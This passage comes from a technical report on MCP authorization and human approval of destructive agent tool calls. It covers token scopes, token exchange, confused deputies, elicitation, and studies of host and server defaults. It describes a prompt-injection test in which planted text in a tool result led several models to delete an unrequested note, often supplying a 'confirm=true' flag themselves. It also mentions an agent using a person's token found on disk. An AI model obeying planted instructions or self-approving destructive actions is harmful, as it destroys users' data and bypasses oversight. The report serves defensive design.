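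Short-lived access tokens often don't limit how long a client keeps its access, because many authorization servers also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the client can use to get new access tokens without involving the user. MCP clients may request one, and the authorization server decides whether to issue it. Li, Tian and Jin report that most OAuth providers withdraw an app's access only after six months without use, and that a few never do. An assistant that checks the database every week would keep its access indefinitely.

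Many programs don't need continuing access to a user's data. Of the 62 apps in the *OAuthHub* study, 43 needed data only during installation or when the user did something, and the other 19 needed it on a schedule. An authorization server could refuse to issue refresh tokens with delete scopes, so that permission to delete lapses within the hour. But the client's token covers both the search and delete scopes, so the employee would probably have to log in again for the next search too.

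### Whether the user is still there

When the server first requires `customers:delete`, the consent screen works a little like a confirmation prompt. It interrupts the agent just before the first deletion and lets the employee stop it. But it shows a permission name rather than the 40 rows, and it doesn't appear before later deletions.

A provider might therefore want to require a recent login before each large deletion. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) explains why MCP has no standard way to do this. A scope sets which operations a client may perform for as long as the grant lasts, but it doesn't track whether the user is still at the keyboard, which can change from hour to hour. If an agent works unattended for days, its token is still based on the original login.

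RFC 9470, an OAuth extension that MCP hasn't adopted, lets a server require a recent login. The server can refuse a call with the error `insufficient_user_authentication` and specify the maximum age of the login in the `max_age` field. The client then sends the user to log in again, and the server can check the time of the new login. WorkOS has a commercial interest in such features, but the authorization page of the July 2026 MCP specification does lack both the error and the field.

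Using scopes to fill the gap could make matters worse. If the server answers a stale login with `insufficient_scope`, the client will request more permissions, even though the provider only wanted to confirm that someone was watching. WorkOS suggests that providers build their own approval page for now and tie each approval to the user, a recent login, and the exact arguments of the call. An MCP server can send the user to that page through an elicitation, but the protocol has no field for how recently the user logged in.

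## Delegated authorization: whose authority the agent carries

A token may have exactly the right scope without showing whether the employee or the employee's agent is making the call. If the token names only the employee, the provider can't set a lower limit for agents than for people. Several OAuth extensions add the agent's name to the token, and some also allow limits much narrower than a scope.

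### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An agent that impersonates an employee has some or all of the employee's rights, and the provider can't tell the agent from the employee. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for the employee.

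Suppose the provider of the customer database wants to let employees delete any number of rows but limit agents to 100 a day. If the agent impersonates the employee, every deletion seems to come from the employee, so the provider has to set the same limit for both. If the token names the agent, the provider can count the agent's deletions separately.

According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), agents often impersonate users in ways that outside services can't detect, for instance by operating a website through a browser. Ordinary OAuth is a little better, because an access token can identify the client that requested it. But a code editor may use the same client identity whether its user clicks a button or its agent makes a call.

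The exchange of tokens works as follows. The host sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the employee, and an actor token, which represents the assistant. The authorization server checks both and decides whether to issue a new token that names both parties. For the deletion, the contents of that token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
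  "aud": "https://crm.example.com/mcp",
  "sub": "employee@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://assistant.example"
  },
  "scope": "customers:delete",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791363660
}
```

`iss` identifies the authorization server that issued the token, and `aud` (audience) identifies the server it is for. `sub` (subject) is the person whose authority the token carries, and `act` is the actor that uses this authority. The last two fields are the times of issue and expiry, here one minute apart.

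If the host sends only the subject token, the result is an impersonation token without an `act` field. A missing `act` field therefore doesn't prove that a person is making the call. An agent that finds a person's token on disk, as the one at PocketOS did, would escape any rule that applies only to tokens with an `act` field. To close this gap, the provider would have to protect large deletions with a requirement that an agent can't easily meet, such as a fresh login.

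### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for a caller who lacks it. Suppose an intern is allowed to read customer records but not delete them, and an MCP server connects to the database with its own login, which can delete anything. When the intern's agent calls `delete_records`, the server checks that the intern's token is genuine but not whether the intern is allowed to delete records. It then deletes them using its own login. The database can't catch the mistake because the request comes from a server that has permission to delete.

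Two rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) are relevant to this problem. The first, the audience rule, requires a server to accept only tokens issued for it. This rule doesn't help in the example, because the intern's token was issued for that server.

The second rule forbids token pass-through, in which a server forwards the caller's token to the service behind it. Forwarding could let the database check the intern's rights itself, but Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that the service behind might treat the token as already checked by the server when it was not. Its logs could also show the wrong source for a request, and if several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one of them can use it at the others. A server that calls another service must therefore use a separate token issued by that service's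 authorization server.

A server can follow both rules and still be a confused deputy, because the separate token may represent the server and carry all its rights. To avoid this, the server has to check what the intern is allowed to do, or exchange the intern's token for one that names the intern as subject and the server as actor, so that the database can apply the intern's permissions. The rules allow this exchange but don't require it.

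Some servers have had to change their design. *Token Audience Validation and Security Compliance* is a design record for Nextcloud MCP server, which connects agents to the file-sharing program Nextcloud. The server passed tokens through by default and offered token exchange as an option. The record proposes removing every pass-through path.

Model Context Protocol also describes a confused-deputy attack on consent itself. It concerns a proxy, an MCP server that gives many hosts access to an outside service but uses a single client identity there:

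1. The employee approves the proxy at the outside service, which stores a cookie recording this consent.
2. An attacker registers a malicious client with the proxy and sends the employee a link.
3. The employee clicks it. The outside service recognises the proxy and the cookie, and skips its consent screen.
4. The proxy sends a login code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can act as the employee.

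To prevent this, the proxy must show its own consent page for each new client before it forwards the employee to the outside service. The page has to name the client, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the code.

### Limits narrower than a scope

There are three main ways to give an agent less than a whole scope.

| Limit | Who writes it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Rich Authorization Request | The provider defines the fields, the host fills them in, and the user approves | The authorization server checks the request, and the provider's server checks each call |
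| Short-lived task token | Whoever runs the authorization server sets the lifetime and may narrow the scope | The provider's server, on each call |
| Restrictable token | Anyone who holds the token, using conditions the provider understands | The provider's server, on each call |

Rich Authorization Requests, defined in RFC 9396, let a client describe the access it wants in structured fields. Each description has a type, which determines what other fields it may contain. A request for the employee's deletion could look like this, with an invented type and the list of rows shortened from 40 to three:

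```json
[
  {
    "type": "https://crm.example.com/record-deletion",
    "locations": ["https://crm.example.com/mcp"],
    "actions": ["delete"],
    "required_mark": "test",
    "rows": [1017, 1018, 1042]
  }
]
```

After the search, the host puts this description in the `authorization_details` field of its authorization request. The authorization server checks the fields and asks the employee to approve the deletion. If the employee agrees, the authorization server issues a token tied to these details. When the agent calls `delete_records`, the server compares the row numbers with the list and confirms that each row carries the test mark. If the model includes row 2210, which belongs to the real customer Testa, the server refuses the call.

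The list of row numbers works better than a maximum of 40 rows would, because it keeps the call idempotent, so repeating it does no further harm. With a maximum, the server would have to remember how many rows the agent had already deleted. Otherwise, the agent could delete 40 in each of several calls.

But the host takes the row numbers from the model's search, so a mistake in the search can end up in the request. If Testa were in the list and the employee approved the list without reading it, only the check for the test mark would protect that row. The provider can also help by showing names on the consent screen, since most people won't recognise a customer by row number.

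MCP has no standard way for a server to require such a request. Its 403 message lists scopes, so a general-purpose host couldn't determine which fields to fill in. The charter of the protocol's authorization group, on the Model Context Protocol website, includes Rich Authorization Requests among its topics for discussion.

A short-lived task token limits how long the agent can act. In an example by Jones and colleagues, a server exchanges the token it received for another that works for one minute at the service behind it. Transaction Tokens, a related IETF design, carry the user's identity and the details of one request through a company's internal services. (The IETF is the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, including OAuth.)

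If its token expired after one minute, the assistant couldn't use permission granted today to delete rows tomorrow morning, when it reads the planted instruction in a new customer's notes. A short lifetime also matters because, under token exchange, cancelling the original token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one, so expiry may be the only thing that ends access. But an agent can delete thousands of rows in a minute, so the token should also include a narrow description of the task.

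A client that requests one token for several services can also receive more access than it needs. The standard treats the request as asking for every listed scope at every listed service. If the customer database and the mail server both recognised a scope named `delete`, a single token for both would let the agent delete emails as well as customer records. The client can avoid this by requesting a separate token for each service.

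The third approach lets whoever holds a token restrict it without asking the authorization server. Macaroons, a token design that Google researchers and colleagues published in 2014, do this with a chain of keyed hashes. A keyed hash is a fingerprint that only someone with the key can compute. The provider starts with a secret key k and a token identifier, and each condition c then adds a step:

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

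s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

The holder of a token with two conditions has the identifier, c₁, c₂ and s₂. To add a third condition, the holder uses s₂ as the key for the next step and passes on the result in place of s₂. To remove c₂, the holder would need s₁, which nobody can feasibly compute from s₂. The server knows k, so it can recompute the chain and check that the call meets every condition. If A is the set of calls that a token permits, adding a condition c leaves only the calls in A that satisfy c, so a new condition can never permit more calls.

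The host could receive a token for deleting customers, add "only rows marked test" and "only before 10:05", and give the restricted copy to the part of the program that sends the model's calls. An administrator's gateway could add another condition. Biscuit, a later design, supports the same kind of restriction with public-key signatures, so a server can verify a token without holding the secret used to create it.

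These restrictions protect the data only if the agent can't reach the original token. The provider also has to support the conditions and reject any token with a condition it doesn't recognize. Under OAuth, the client normally doesn't need to interpret an access token's contents, so even if a provider issued a macaroon, an ordinary MCP host wouldn't recognize it as a token it could add conditions to.

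*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used login standard, has the same goal. When one agent delegates to another, the second must never receive more permissions than the first had. Systems have to validate the entire chain of delegations to enforce this, whereas a macaroon's holder can't remove a condition.

### When the company decides which hosts may connect

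In ordinary MCP authorization, each employee connects each host to each server. A company may not want to let employees decide which connections to make, since they could connect an unapproved program or a personal account. Enterprise-managed authorization, an optional extension to MCP, moves that decision to the company's identity provider, the service staff use to log in to work programs.

Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the process. For the employee's assistant, it would go like this:

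1. An administrator approves the customer database's MCP server in the identity provider and sets which employees may use it, for example by group or role.
2. The employee logs in to the host with a company account. The host stores the proof of identity that it receives.
3. The host sends this proof to the identity provider and requests a grant for the customer database's server.
4. The identity provider checks the company's policy. If the policy allows the connection, it signs a short-lived grant called an ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant). Otherwise, the host gets an error.
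5. The host sends the grant to the MCP server's own authorization server, which checks the signature, intended recipient, issuer and expiry.
6. That authorization server issues an access token, and the host uses it to call `query_customers`.

Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* describes an ID-JAG as a statement that a particular user may reach a particular server through a particular client. The company can therefore let staff use the customer database from an approved assistant but not from a code editor.

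The current draft of *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) leaves the provider's authorization server to decide whether to accept the grant and which scopes to give, so the company doesn't fully control the token. The grant can also carry structured details of the kind RFC 9396 defines, so an identity provider could in principle pass on a rule limiting the agent to certain rows. But the identity provider decides before the agent has searched for anything, so it would normally approve a connection rather than a particular deletion.

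The employee never sees a consent screen for the server. This avoids repetitive clicking but removes a chance for the employee to stop an unwanted request. In the ordinary flow, the first deletion could lead to a new consent screen. In this flow, clients must not send the user to the MCP server's authorization page, and the documentation tells them only to handle scope errors "gracefully". A company that wants a person to approve deletions needs a separate rule.

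Model Context Protocol also states that withdrawing an employee's access at the identity provider takes effect immediately across all clients. That seems too strong, because the MCP server checks tokens from its own authorization server and doesn't consult the identity provider on each call. If an access token were issued at 9:00 for one hour and the company withdrew access at 9:15, the token would presumably still work at 9:30 unless the MCP server's provider also learned of the change.

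The maintainers declared the extension stable on 18 June 2026. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026), the Model Context Protocol blog post announcing this, named Okta as the first supported identity provider and Claude and the code editor Visual Studio Code as clients. Seven companies' servers supported the extension: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. For comparison, Claude's directory listed over 950 servers in late July, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

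Adoption may have grown since, but little public evidence shows how many organisations use the extension. On the day of the launch, Okta (2026) described the support in Claude as a beta programme. Five days later, it listed more than 25 early adopters of Cross App Access, its name for the underlying method. That list includes hosts, servers and other identity companies, so it doesn't show how many combinations of the three work together. The extension is also off by default.

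### A delegation signed by the user

In token exchange, the authorization server states that the agent may act for the user. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that users sign this statement themselves. Their scheme uses three tokens:

- A user ID token identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- An agent ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
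- A delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two. It sets an expiry time or a way to withdraw permission, and can include the agent's goal and limits.

The information about the agent could support rules that ordinary tokens can't. In one example, a doctor's text-only agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's credentials. The agent can't process a video assessment in the patient's record, so it makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard warning about missing information. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have requested that a person review the video.

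South and colleagues distinguish between limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", and limits on resources, such as a folder or a database. They recommend enforcing the resource limits, because ordinary software can list resources and check access to them without interpreting language. A user could still write the limit in plain words. A language model would translate it into a formal rule, and the user would check the rule before it took effect. For the employee, "delete only our test rows" might become a rule that permits deleting only rows with the test mark.

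They acknowledge several problems with this plan. The model may translate the instruction wrongly, and the user may miss the error, especially in a long policy. A prompt injection could also influence the translation. If the rule applies to an outside service, that service has to enforce it. They leave it to future work to test how reliably models translate such rules.

The login part of the scheme also has drawbacks. Users may have to sign in separately for each service, much as they do when setting up a new email program. The identity provider can see which services a person's agents use, which creates a privacy risk. Verifiable credentials, signed statements that the holder can present directly to a service, would reduce this tracking, but they lack some of the established support for refreshing and withdrawing access.

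A valid signature also may not show that the user has read the delegation token's limits. The host would probably create the token and ask the user to press a button to sign it, in which case the signature would show only that someone had used the user's signing key.

### IETF drafts and objections to them

The identity-chaining draft, on which the ID-JAG builds, is the furthest along of the IETF's work on delegation. It reached a last call for comments in April 2026, a late step before approval as a proposed standard, according to IESG's *Last Call* (2026). The OAuth working group has adopted the ID-JAG draft, which was at revision 04 in May, so MCP declared its extension stable while the grant format could still change. Attesto Phoenix's *Identity Assertion grant (ID-JAG / MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization)*, the documentation of a software library that supports the method, already refers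 to revision 06.

Two proposals for naming agents are individual drafts, which no working group has adopted. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing standards lack a consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token. The draft would supply one and classify types of actor. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out six ways to record the actors in a chain, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. Both drafts expire before the end of 2026 unless renewed.

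*AI Identity* (2026) argues more broadly that OAuth is a poor foundation for agents because it assumes a person who is present to consent and a single delegation from one client to one server. Agents often act long after the user has left and call several services in turn. Developers who use OAuth unchanged therefore let agents replay the user's token or give them broad, permanent keys.

The first part of this objection is only partly right. South and colleagues point out that one of OAuth's main requirements was that access could continue while the user was offline. But plain OAuth lacks a way to reach an absent user when a new decision comes up. *AI Identity* notes that CIBA, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets a user approve a request on a different device from the one that made it. An agent working overnight could therefore ask for approval on the employee's phone, though it might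 have to wait until morning for an answer.

The objection about chains is stronger. Token exchange can record several actors by placing one `act` field inside another. But under the standard, a server must base its access decision only on the subject, the token's other main fields and the current actor, not on earlier actors. If the employee's assistant hands the deletion to a helper agent, the provider's limit of 100 rows a day for the assistant no longer applies, because the helper is the current actor. The authorization server could refuse the exchange or give the helper a narrower token, but the standard leaves that to local policy.

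## Who asks a human before a destructive call

A token can permit a deletion, and even identify the agent requesting it, without anyone checking the 40 rows to be deleted. The host can prompt the user before forwarding the call, or the server can hold the call and ask the user through the host, using what MCP calls elicitation. Most providers of destructive tools rely on the host to ask, but most open-source hosts don't ask by default.

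### How a server asks through the host

Suppose the provider of `delete_records` wants the employee to confirm large deletions. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the server answers the call with a question instead of deleting anything. This example leaves out routine metadata:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
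      "confirm_delete": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Delete 40 rows from the production customer table?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "confirmed": { "type": "boolean", "default": false }
            },
            "required": ["confirmed"]
          }
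        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "..."
  }
}
```

The host shows the employee a form that identifies the server. It then repeats the original call under a new ID, with the answer attached (the list of rows is shortened to three):

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_records",
    "arguments": { "rows": [1017, 1018, 1042] },
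    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_delete": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "confirmed": true }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "..."
  }
}
```

The `action` field is `accept` if the user submitted the form, `decline` if the user refused, and `cancel` if the user closed the form without choosing.

The two calls are independent, so the server can put whatever it needs to remember in `requestState`, which the host must return unchanged. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) tells servers to assume an attacker could have altered this string. The string should be tamper-proof and contain the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the call's important arguments. Without the digest, a faulty or malicious host could get confirmation to delete 40 test rows and then attach it to a call that deletes other rows.

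In earlier versions of the protocol, the server sent its question over a connection that both sides had to keep open, which was awkward for online services that run many interchangeable copies of a server. In the release post by Model Context Protocol (2026), Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase said the old design made elicitation difficult to support, and that the new one lets Supabase's tools ask for confirmation before running a query that would delete data. Elicitation may therefore become more common.

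A form can contain only simple fields, such as text, numbers and choices, so the provider would have to fit the names of 40 customers into the message. In URL mode, the host instead asks the user to open a web page run by the server, and that page can show the full list. `accept` then means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server has to find out for itself whether the user approved the deletion.

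In form mode, an `accept` doesn't prove that a person answered, because the host writes the reply. In the official Python SDK for the Model Context Protocol, the application registers a function that answers elicitations, and a developer could write one that always accepts. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, the option that bypasses all approvals also accepts every elicitation, according to *MCP Server Elicitations in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026). Another setting, listed in OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, can reject them automatically.

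### What the server can't see

With each request, the host declares whether it can show elicitations, and a server must not send one to a host that can't show it. But no field records whether the host has already asked the user. The `tools/call` message for `delete_records` looks the same whether the employee approved deleting the 40 rows a second ago, chose "always allow" last month, or never saw a prompt.

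The provider has to decide whether the tool runs anyway (fail-open) or refuses (fail-closed) when the host can't relay the question to a human. The specification requires servers to handle this case but doesn't specify which behavior to use.

Yao and colleagues give examples of providers who chose to let calls proceed without confirmation. The confirmation rules of a server for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, let calls through by default if elicitation is unavailable. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". That reasoning fails with hosts that don't prompt. Another server, in the official registry, has a tool that asks before it drops a database but goes ahead if it can't ask. If a user connects this server to the coding assistant Cline or the chat program LibreChat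 with their default settings, neither the server nor the host asks the user first.

### Confirmation on the server's side

In a preprint, Yao and colleagues measured how often this happens. They sampled 1,000 registry repositories, taking the 200 most popular and drawing 800 at random from the rest. They counted a tool as destructive if calling it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. A program searched the code for tools that looked destructive. Two language models from different companies then sorted a sample of those tools into five tiers, and a third model settled disagreements.

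| Tier | What happens by default before the tool acts | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | No confirmation and no destructive annotation | 70% |
| T1 | A destructive annotation, but no confirmation | 20% |
| T2 | A confirmation that the model can supply itself, such as the argument `confirm=true` | 8.9% |
| T3 | An elicitation, but the tool runs anyway if the host can't relay it | 0.2% |
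| T4 | The tool refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

The first two tiers together make up the 90% of destructive tools that have no confirmation on the server (95% interval 82% to 95%). The split between them is much less certain, with an interval of 6.1% to 44% for T1 alone, because the search program missed most destructive tools. The researchers had models list every tool in 40 of the repositories and found 319 destructive ones, only 54 of which the program had flagged. The corrected shares therefore depend heavily on those 40 repositories, although leaving out any one of them keeps the 90% figure between 87% and 91%.

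Providers who use elicitation often don't insist on an answer. Nineteen of the 1,000 repositories contained a total of 168 tools that elicit by default before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, 38 of these tools refuse, 30 proceed, and 100 fall back on a flag that the model can set. So 77% of the tools can run without a person's approval.

Two people checked a sample of 60 tools without seeing the models' labels. They agreed with the models on the tier for 58, but the models were more likely to label an action, such as renaming a project, as destructive. The researchers estimate that correcting for this would remove about 12% of the tools they counted as destructive.

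### What hosts do by default

Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source hosts, of which 25 were applications, such as coding assistants and chat programs, and 16 were software kits for building agents. An AI coding agent traced what happens to an ordinary MCP call in a fresh installation of each. A second agent, from another company, retraced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for every one.

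| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Applications | Software kits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts the user | 7 | 0 |
| Decides from the tool's annotations | 1 | 0 |
| A language model decides | 1 | 0 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 |

The seven applications that prompt include the editors VS Code and Zed and Google's Gemini CLI. VS Code doesn't prompt for tools marked read-only, and the coding agent Crush, which also prompts, approves calls automatically when it runs without a user present. Three of the applications without an approval step have narrower checks. LobeHub, for example, asks the user about blacklisted shell commands and files that hold passwords, but wouldn't ask about a call to `delete_records`.

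Marking a tool as destructive with `destructiveHint: true` made no difference in 39 of the 41 hosts. Some of those hosts ask for approval with or without the annotation, and the rest have no approval step. Setting it therefore mainly affects Codex CLI.

The makers of software kits leave approval to application developers, as Microsoft does with Agent Framework. Seven of the 16 kits offer an approval option that is off by default, and five others let the developer insert a check before each call. The remaining four offer neither. This arrangement works if application developers add the approval step themselves.

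Many applications apparently don't ask a human before a destructive call. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) searched GitHub for applications that use MCP servers and found 1,723 with at least ten stars. A language model read up to 20 relevant files from each and looked for a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it. It found such a step in 638 of the 1,714 applications it could classify, or 37.2%. Lists that let the user switch servers or tools on and off were more common, at 77.2%, but this control lets a tool run without further approval once it is on. One in five applications had neither control.

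The 37.2% figure understates how careful developers are, because about a tenth of the programs are infrastructure that manages or relays to servers and may have no user to ask. It also overstates how well users are protected, because Majeed and colleagues counted any approval step in the code, even if it was off by default. They give the desktop assistant 5ire as an example of a program that asks before each call, but Yao and colleagues found no approval step on its default path. Both could be right if the step is optional or the code changed between the two studies.

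### Pairing servers with hosts

Whether the user sees a question depends on both sides, so Yao and colleagues paired each of 269 destructive tools in their sample with each host. They then worked out what the default settings would do, giving tools from under-sampled groups more weight. For the 25 applications, the results were:

| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The host prompts the user | 31.9% |
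| The server asks through elicitation | 2.0% |
| The server asks another way, such as an approval web page | 0.9% |
| The server refuses | 0.4% |
| A language model in the host decides | 3.9% |
| The call runs without any approval step | 60.7% |

The last figure is close to the share of applications without an approval step (16 of 25, or 64%). On those hosts, servers asked the user in only a few percent of pairs, so the result depends mostly on which hosts the researchers chose. Including the software kits raises the unapproved share to 74.9%. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, to the 25 applications instead lowers it to 47.5%, almost exactly the share expected if those seven never let a destructive call through unapproved. However, the researchers relied on documentation for these products because they couldn't read the code.

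These percentages also don't describe users or calls, because a host with a million users counts as much as one with a thousand, and people don't connect tools to hosts at random. Users and administrators also change the defaults, making them stricter or looser. The study measures whether a prompt appears, but not whether anyone reads it.

### Planted deletions

Yao and colleagues built a small test server to see what happens when nobody asks a human before a deletion. It had one tool to list notes and one to delete them. The user asked an agent to list the notes and delete a particular one. The returned list contained a planted instruction to delete a second note.

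The researchers ran this on four of the kits with five inexpensive models. In one version of the server, the deletion tool had only an annotation marking it as destructive. In another, it required the argument `confirm=true`, and the researchers tried planted texts that did and didn't mention this argument. They ran each model 240 times.

| Model | Runs in which the planted deletion succeeded, of 240 |
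|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 215 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 153 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 101 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 |

Four of the models deleted the second note in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did. The choice of kit made little difference, with 105 to 126 successful deletions on each. Where the tool had only an annotation, all 180 attempts succeeded, so the model was the only safeguard. The test didn't include the most capable models available in 2026, which may resist planted instructions better. It also doesn't show how often attackers plant them.

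The `confirm=true` argument did little to help. When the planted text didn't mention it, the models still supplied it in 127 of 169 attempted deletions, since the tool's argument list and refusal message both named it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ignored every planted instruction, but for the deletion the user had requested, it supplied the argument on its first call in 135 of 160 runs without asking the user. A provider who reads `confirm=true` as a sign of human approval will usually be wrong.

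### Which change would help most

Yao and colleagues recalculated the pairs under three rules. These are the figures for the 25 applications. The last column covers tools that the search program flagged but the models classified as non-destructive.

| Rule | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs that the server refuses | Non-destructive pairs in which the user gets a question |
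|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitations | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool is annotated as read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person answers | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying every elicitation lowers the unapproved share by only four percentage points, because servers never send one for most destructive tools.

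Under the second change, the host prompts for every tool without a reassuring label, as the protocol's defaults suggest. This works much better than the first change because it doesn't depend on the provider doing anything. It still misses the 5.4% of pairs in which a destructive tool has such a label and no confirmation of its own. The true figure is probably higher, since at least 10.6% of pairs across all 41 hosts ran unapproved when the researchers included the destructive tools that their search program had missed.

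The drawback is a large number of prompts. Among the non-destructive tools, the share of pairs that interrupt the user rises from 32.5% to 82.6%. This covers only the harmless tools that looked dangerous enough for the program to flag. It leaves out ordinary search tools, and a strict host would also prompt for those without annotations. Providers could remove most of those prompts by labelling their tools, an incentive they lack while hosts ignore the labels.

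If every destructive tool refused to run without an answer, no destructive call would run unapproved, but 71.0% of pairs would end in a refusal because 18 of the 25 applications don't show elicitations by default. Some of these refusals would be pointless. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the user would already have approved the call when the host asked, but the server would refuse because it couldn't detect the approval. In Crush or Zed, for example, the employee would approve the deletion of the 40 rows and then get an error.

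The evidence therefore favours changing the hosts' defaults first. A provider can still reasonably make an especially dangerous tool, such as one that drops a whole database, fail-closed if losing some users is better than losing their data.

### How Codex CLI uses annotations

Codex CLI is one host that uses the hints to decide when to ask the user. According to Yao and colleagues, it runs a tool without asking if the tool is annotated as read-only and not as destructive, or if it is annotated as both non-destructive and closed-world. Otherwise it prompts.

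With the annotations from the employee's assistant, `query_customers` would run at once, while `delete_records` and `send_email` would each trigger a prompt. The email triggers one because `openWorldHint` marks the tool as reaching the outside world. A host that skipped the prompt for every non-destructive tool would let the email through, since the protocol classes sending a message as additive rather than destructive.

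Codex always requires approval for a tool annotated as destructive, even if the tool is also marked read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Under the protocol, `destructiveHint` has no meaning on a read-only tool, and Codex originally followed that rule. The code change *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls* reversed this in February 2026. The check looks for an explicit value of true, so a read-only tool that omits `destructiveHint` doesn't cause a prompt.

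Accounts differ on whether Codex's `auto` mode asks the user before running a tool that has no annotations. Vaughan (2026), in *The Writes Mode*, says it does not, but under the rule that Yao and colleagues read in the source code, it would ask. The February code matches Vaughan's account, because it looked for explicit warnings and ignored missing values. OpenAI may have tightened the rule later.

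The `writes` mode, which OpenAI added in July 2026, is stricter. Vaughan explains that only tools annotated as read-only run freely, and that the user can't approve a tool for the rest of the session, so every call to any other tool brings a new prompt. In *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, Vaughan adds that a user can block a connected app's destructive tools altogether. That block relies on the provider to declare a tool destructive, so a deletion tool with a false label would escape it.

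Codex users can send approval requests to a reviewer agent instead of a person. This agent is a second model that checks for risks such as data theft and destructive actions. OpenAI includes in the requests the agent can review any MCP calls that need approval because of their annotations. If the review fails or times out, the call doesn't run. When Yao and colleagues ran Codex without an interactive user, it blocked the deletion because no one could approve it.

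### Letting hosts declare that they ask

Yao and colleagues propose that MCP let a host declare that it obtains human approval. A server could then run `delete_records` if the host had asked the employee, elicit approval if the host could relay a question, and refuse only if neither was possible. This would remove the pointless refusals, but the remaining hosts still wouldn't be usable with fail-closed tools. By the study's figures, about 65% of pairs across all 41 hosts would still end in refusal, which would give the hosts' makers a reason to add a prompt.

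The declaration would be only as trustworthy as the host that makes it. A server that relies on a form already has to trust the host to report the user's actual answer, so this is less of a weakness than it seems. Carelessness is a bigger risk than deceit. If a software kit set the declaration by default, every application built with it would declare human approval, even those whose developers never added a prompt.

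A single declaration for the whole host would also be too coarse, because VS Code prompts for some calls and not others. Since July 2026 hosts have sent their capabilities with every request, so a host could in principle report whether a person had approved each call. The standard would then have to define which approvals count. An employee who chose "always allow" last month approved the tool but never saw these 40 rows, and no person sees them when Codex's reviewer agent approves the deletion.

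## Rules written by application developers and administrators

If a company never wants an agent to delete live customer records, its application developers and administrators can write this rule once as a policy, and software can apply it to every tool call without asking a person each time. Such policies can use facts that a tool provider doesn't have, such as which database holds live data, which email addresses are internal and what the agent is for.

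### Two rules for `delete_records`

Suppose `delete_records` requires two arguments: `environment`, which selects the database, and `rows`, a list of row numbers. The developer could write a Python function that runs before each call, where `is_test_row` looks up a row's test mark:

```python
def check_delete_records(args):
    env, rows = args["environment"], args["rows"]
    if not all(is_test_row(env, row) for row in rows):
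        return "deny"
    if len(rows) > 100:
        return "ask"
    return "allow"
```

This rule allows the employee's 40 test rows but refuses any list that includes the real customer Testa.

The administrator could write a rule in Cedar, a policy language developed by Amazon's cloud division, AWS:

```text
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"CustomerDB___delete_records",
  resource
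)
unless {
  ["staging", "development"].contains(context.input.environment)
};
```

This rule stops every agent from deleting rows in any database except the two named. If the administrator had instead forbidden deletion only where `environment` is `"production"`, the rule would not cover a new live database with another name. Microsoft likewise advises developers to check arguments against known-good values instead of trying to filter out bad ones.

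Both rules check arguments that the model wrote, so they work only if those arguments determine what the tool does. If the server ignored `environment` and always used the production database, the model could write "staging" and delete live rows. Rules can also use facts that the model can't change. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a discount rule that takes the order quantity from the model's call, where the model can misstate it, and the customer's tier from a login token, which the model can't alter.

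### Where the rules run

| Place | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
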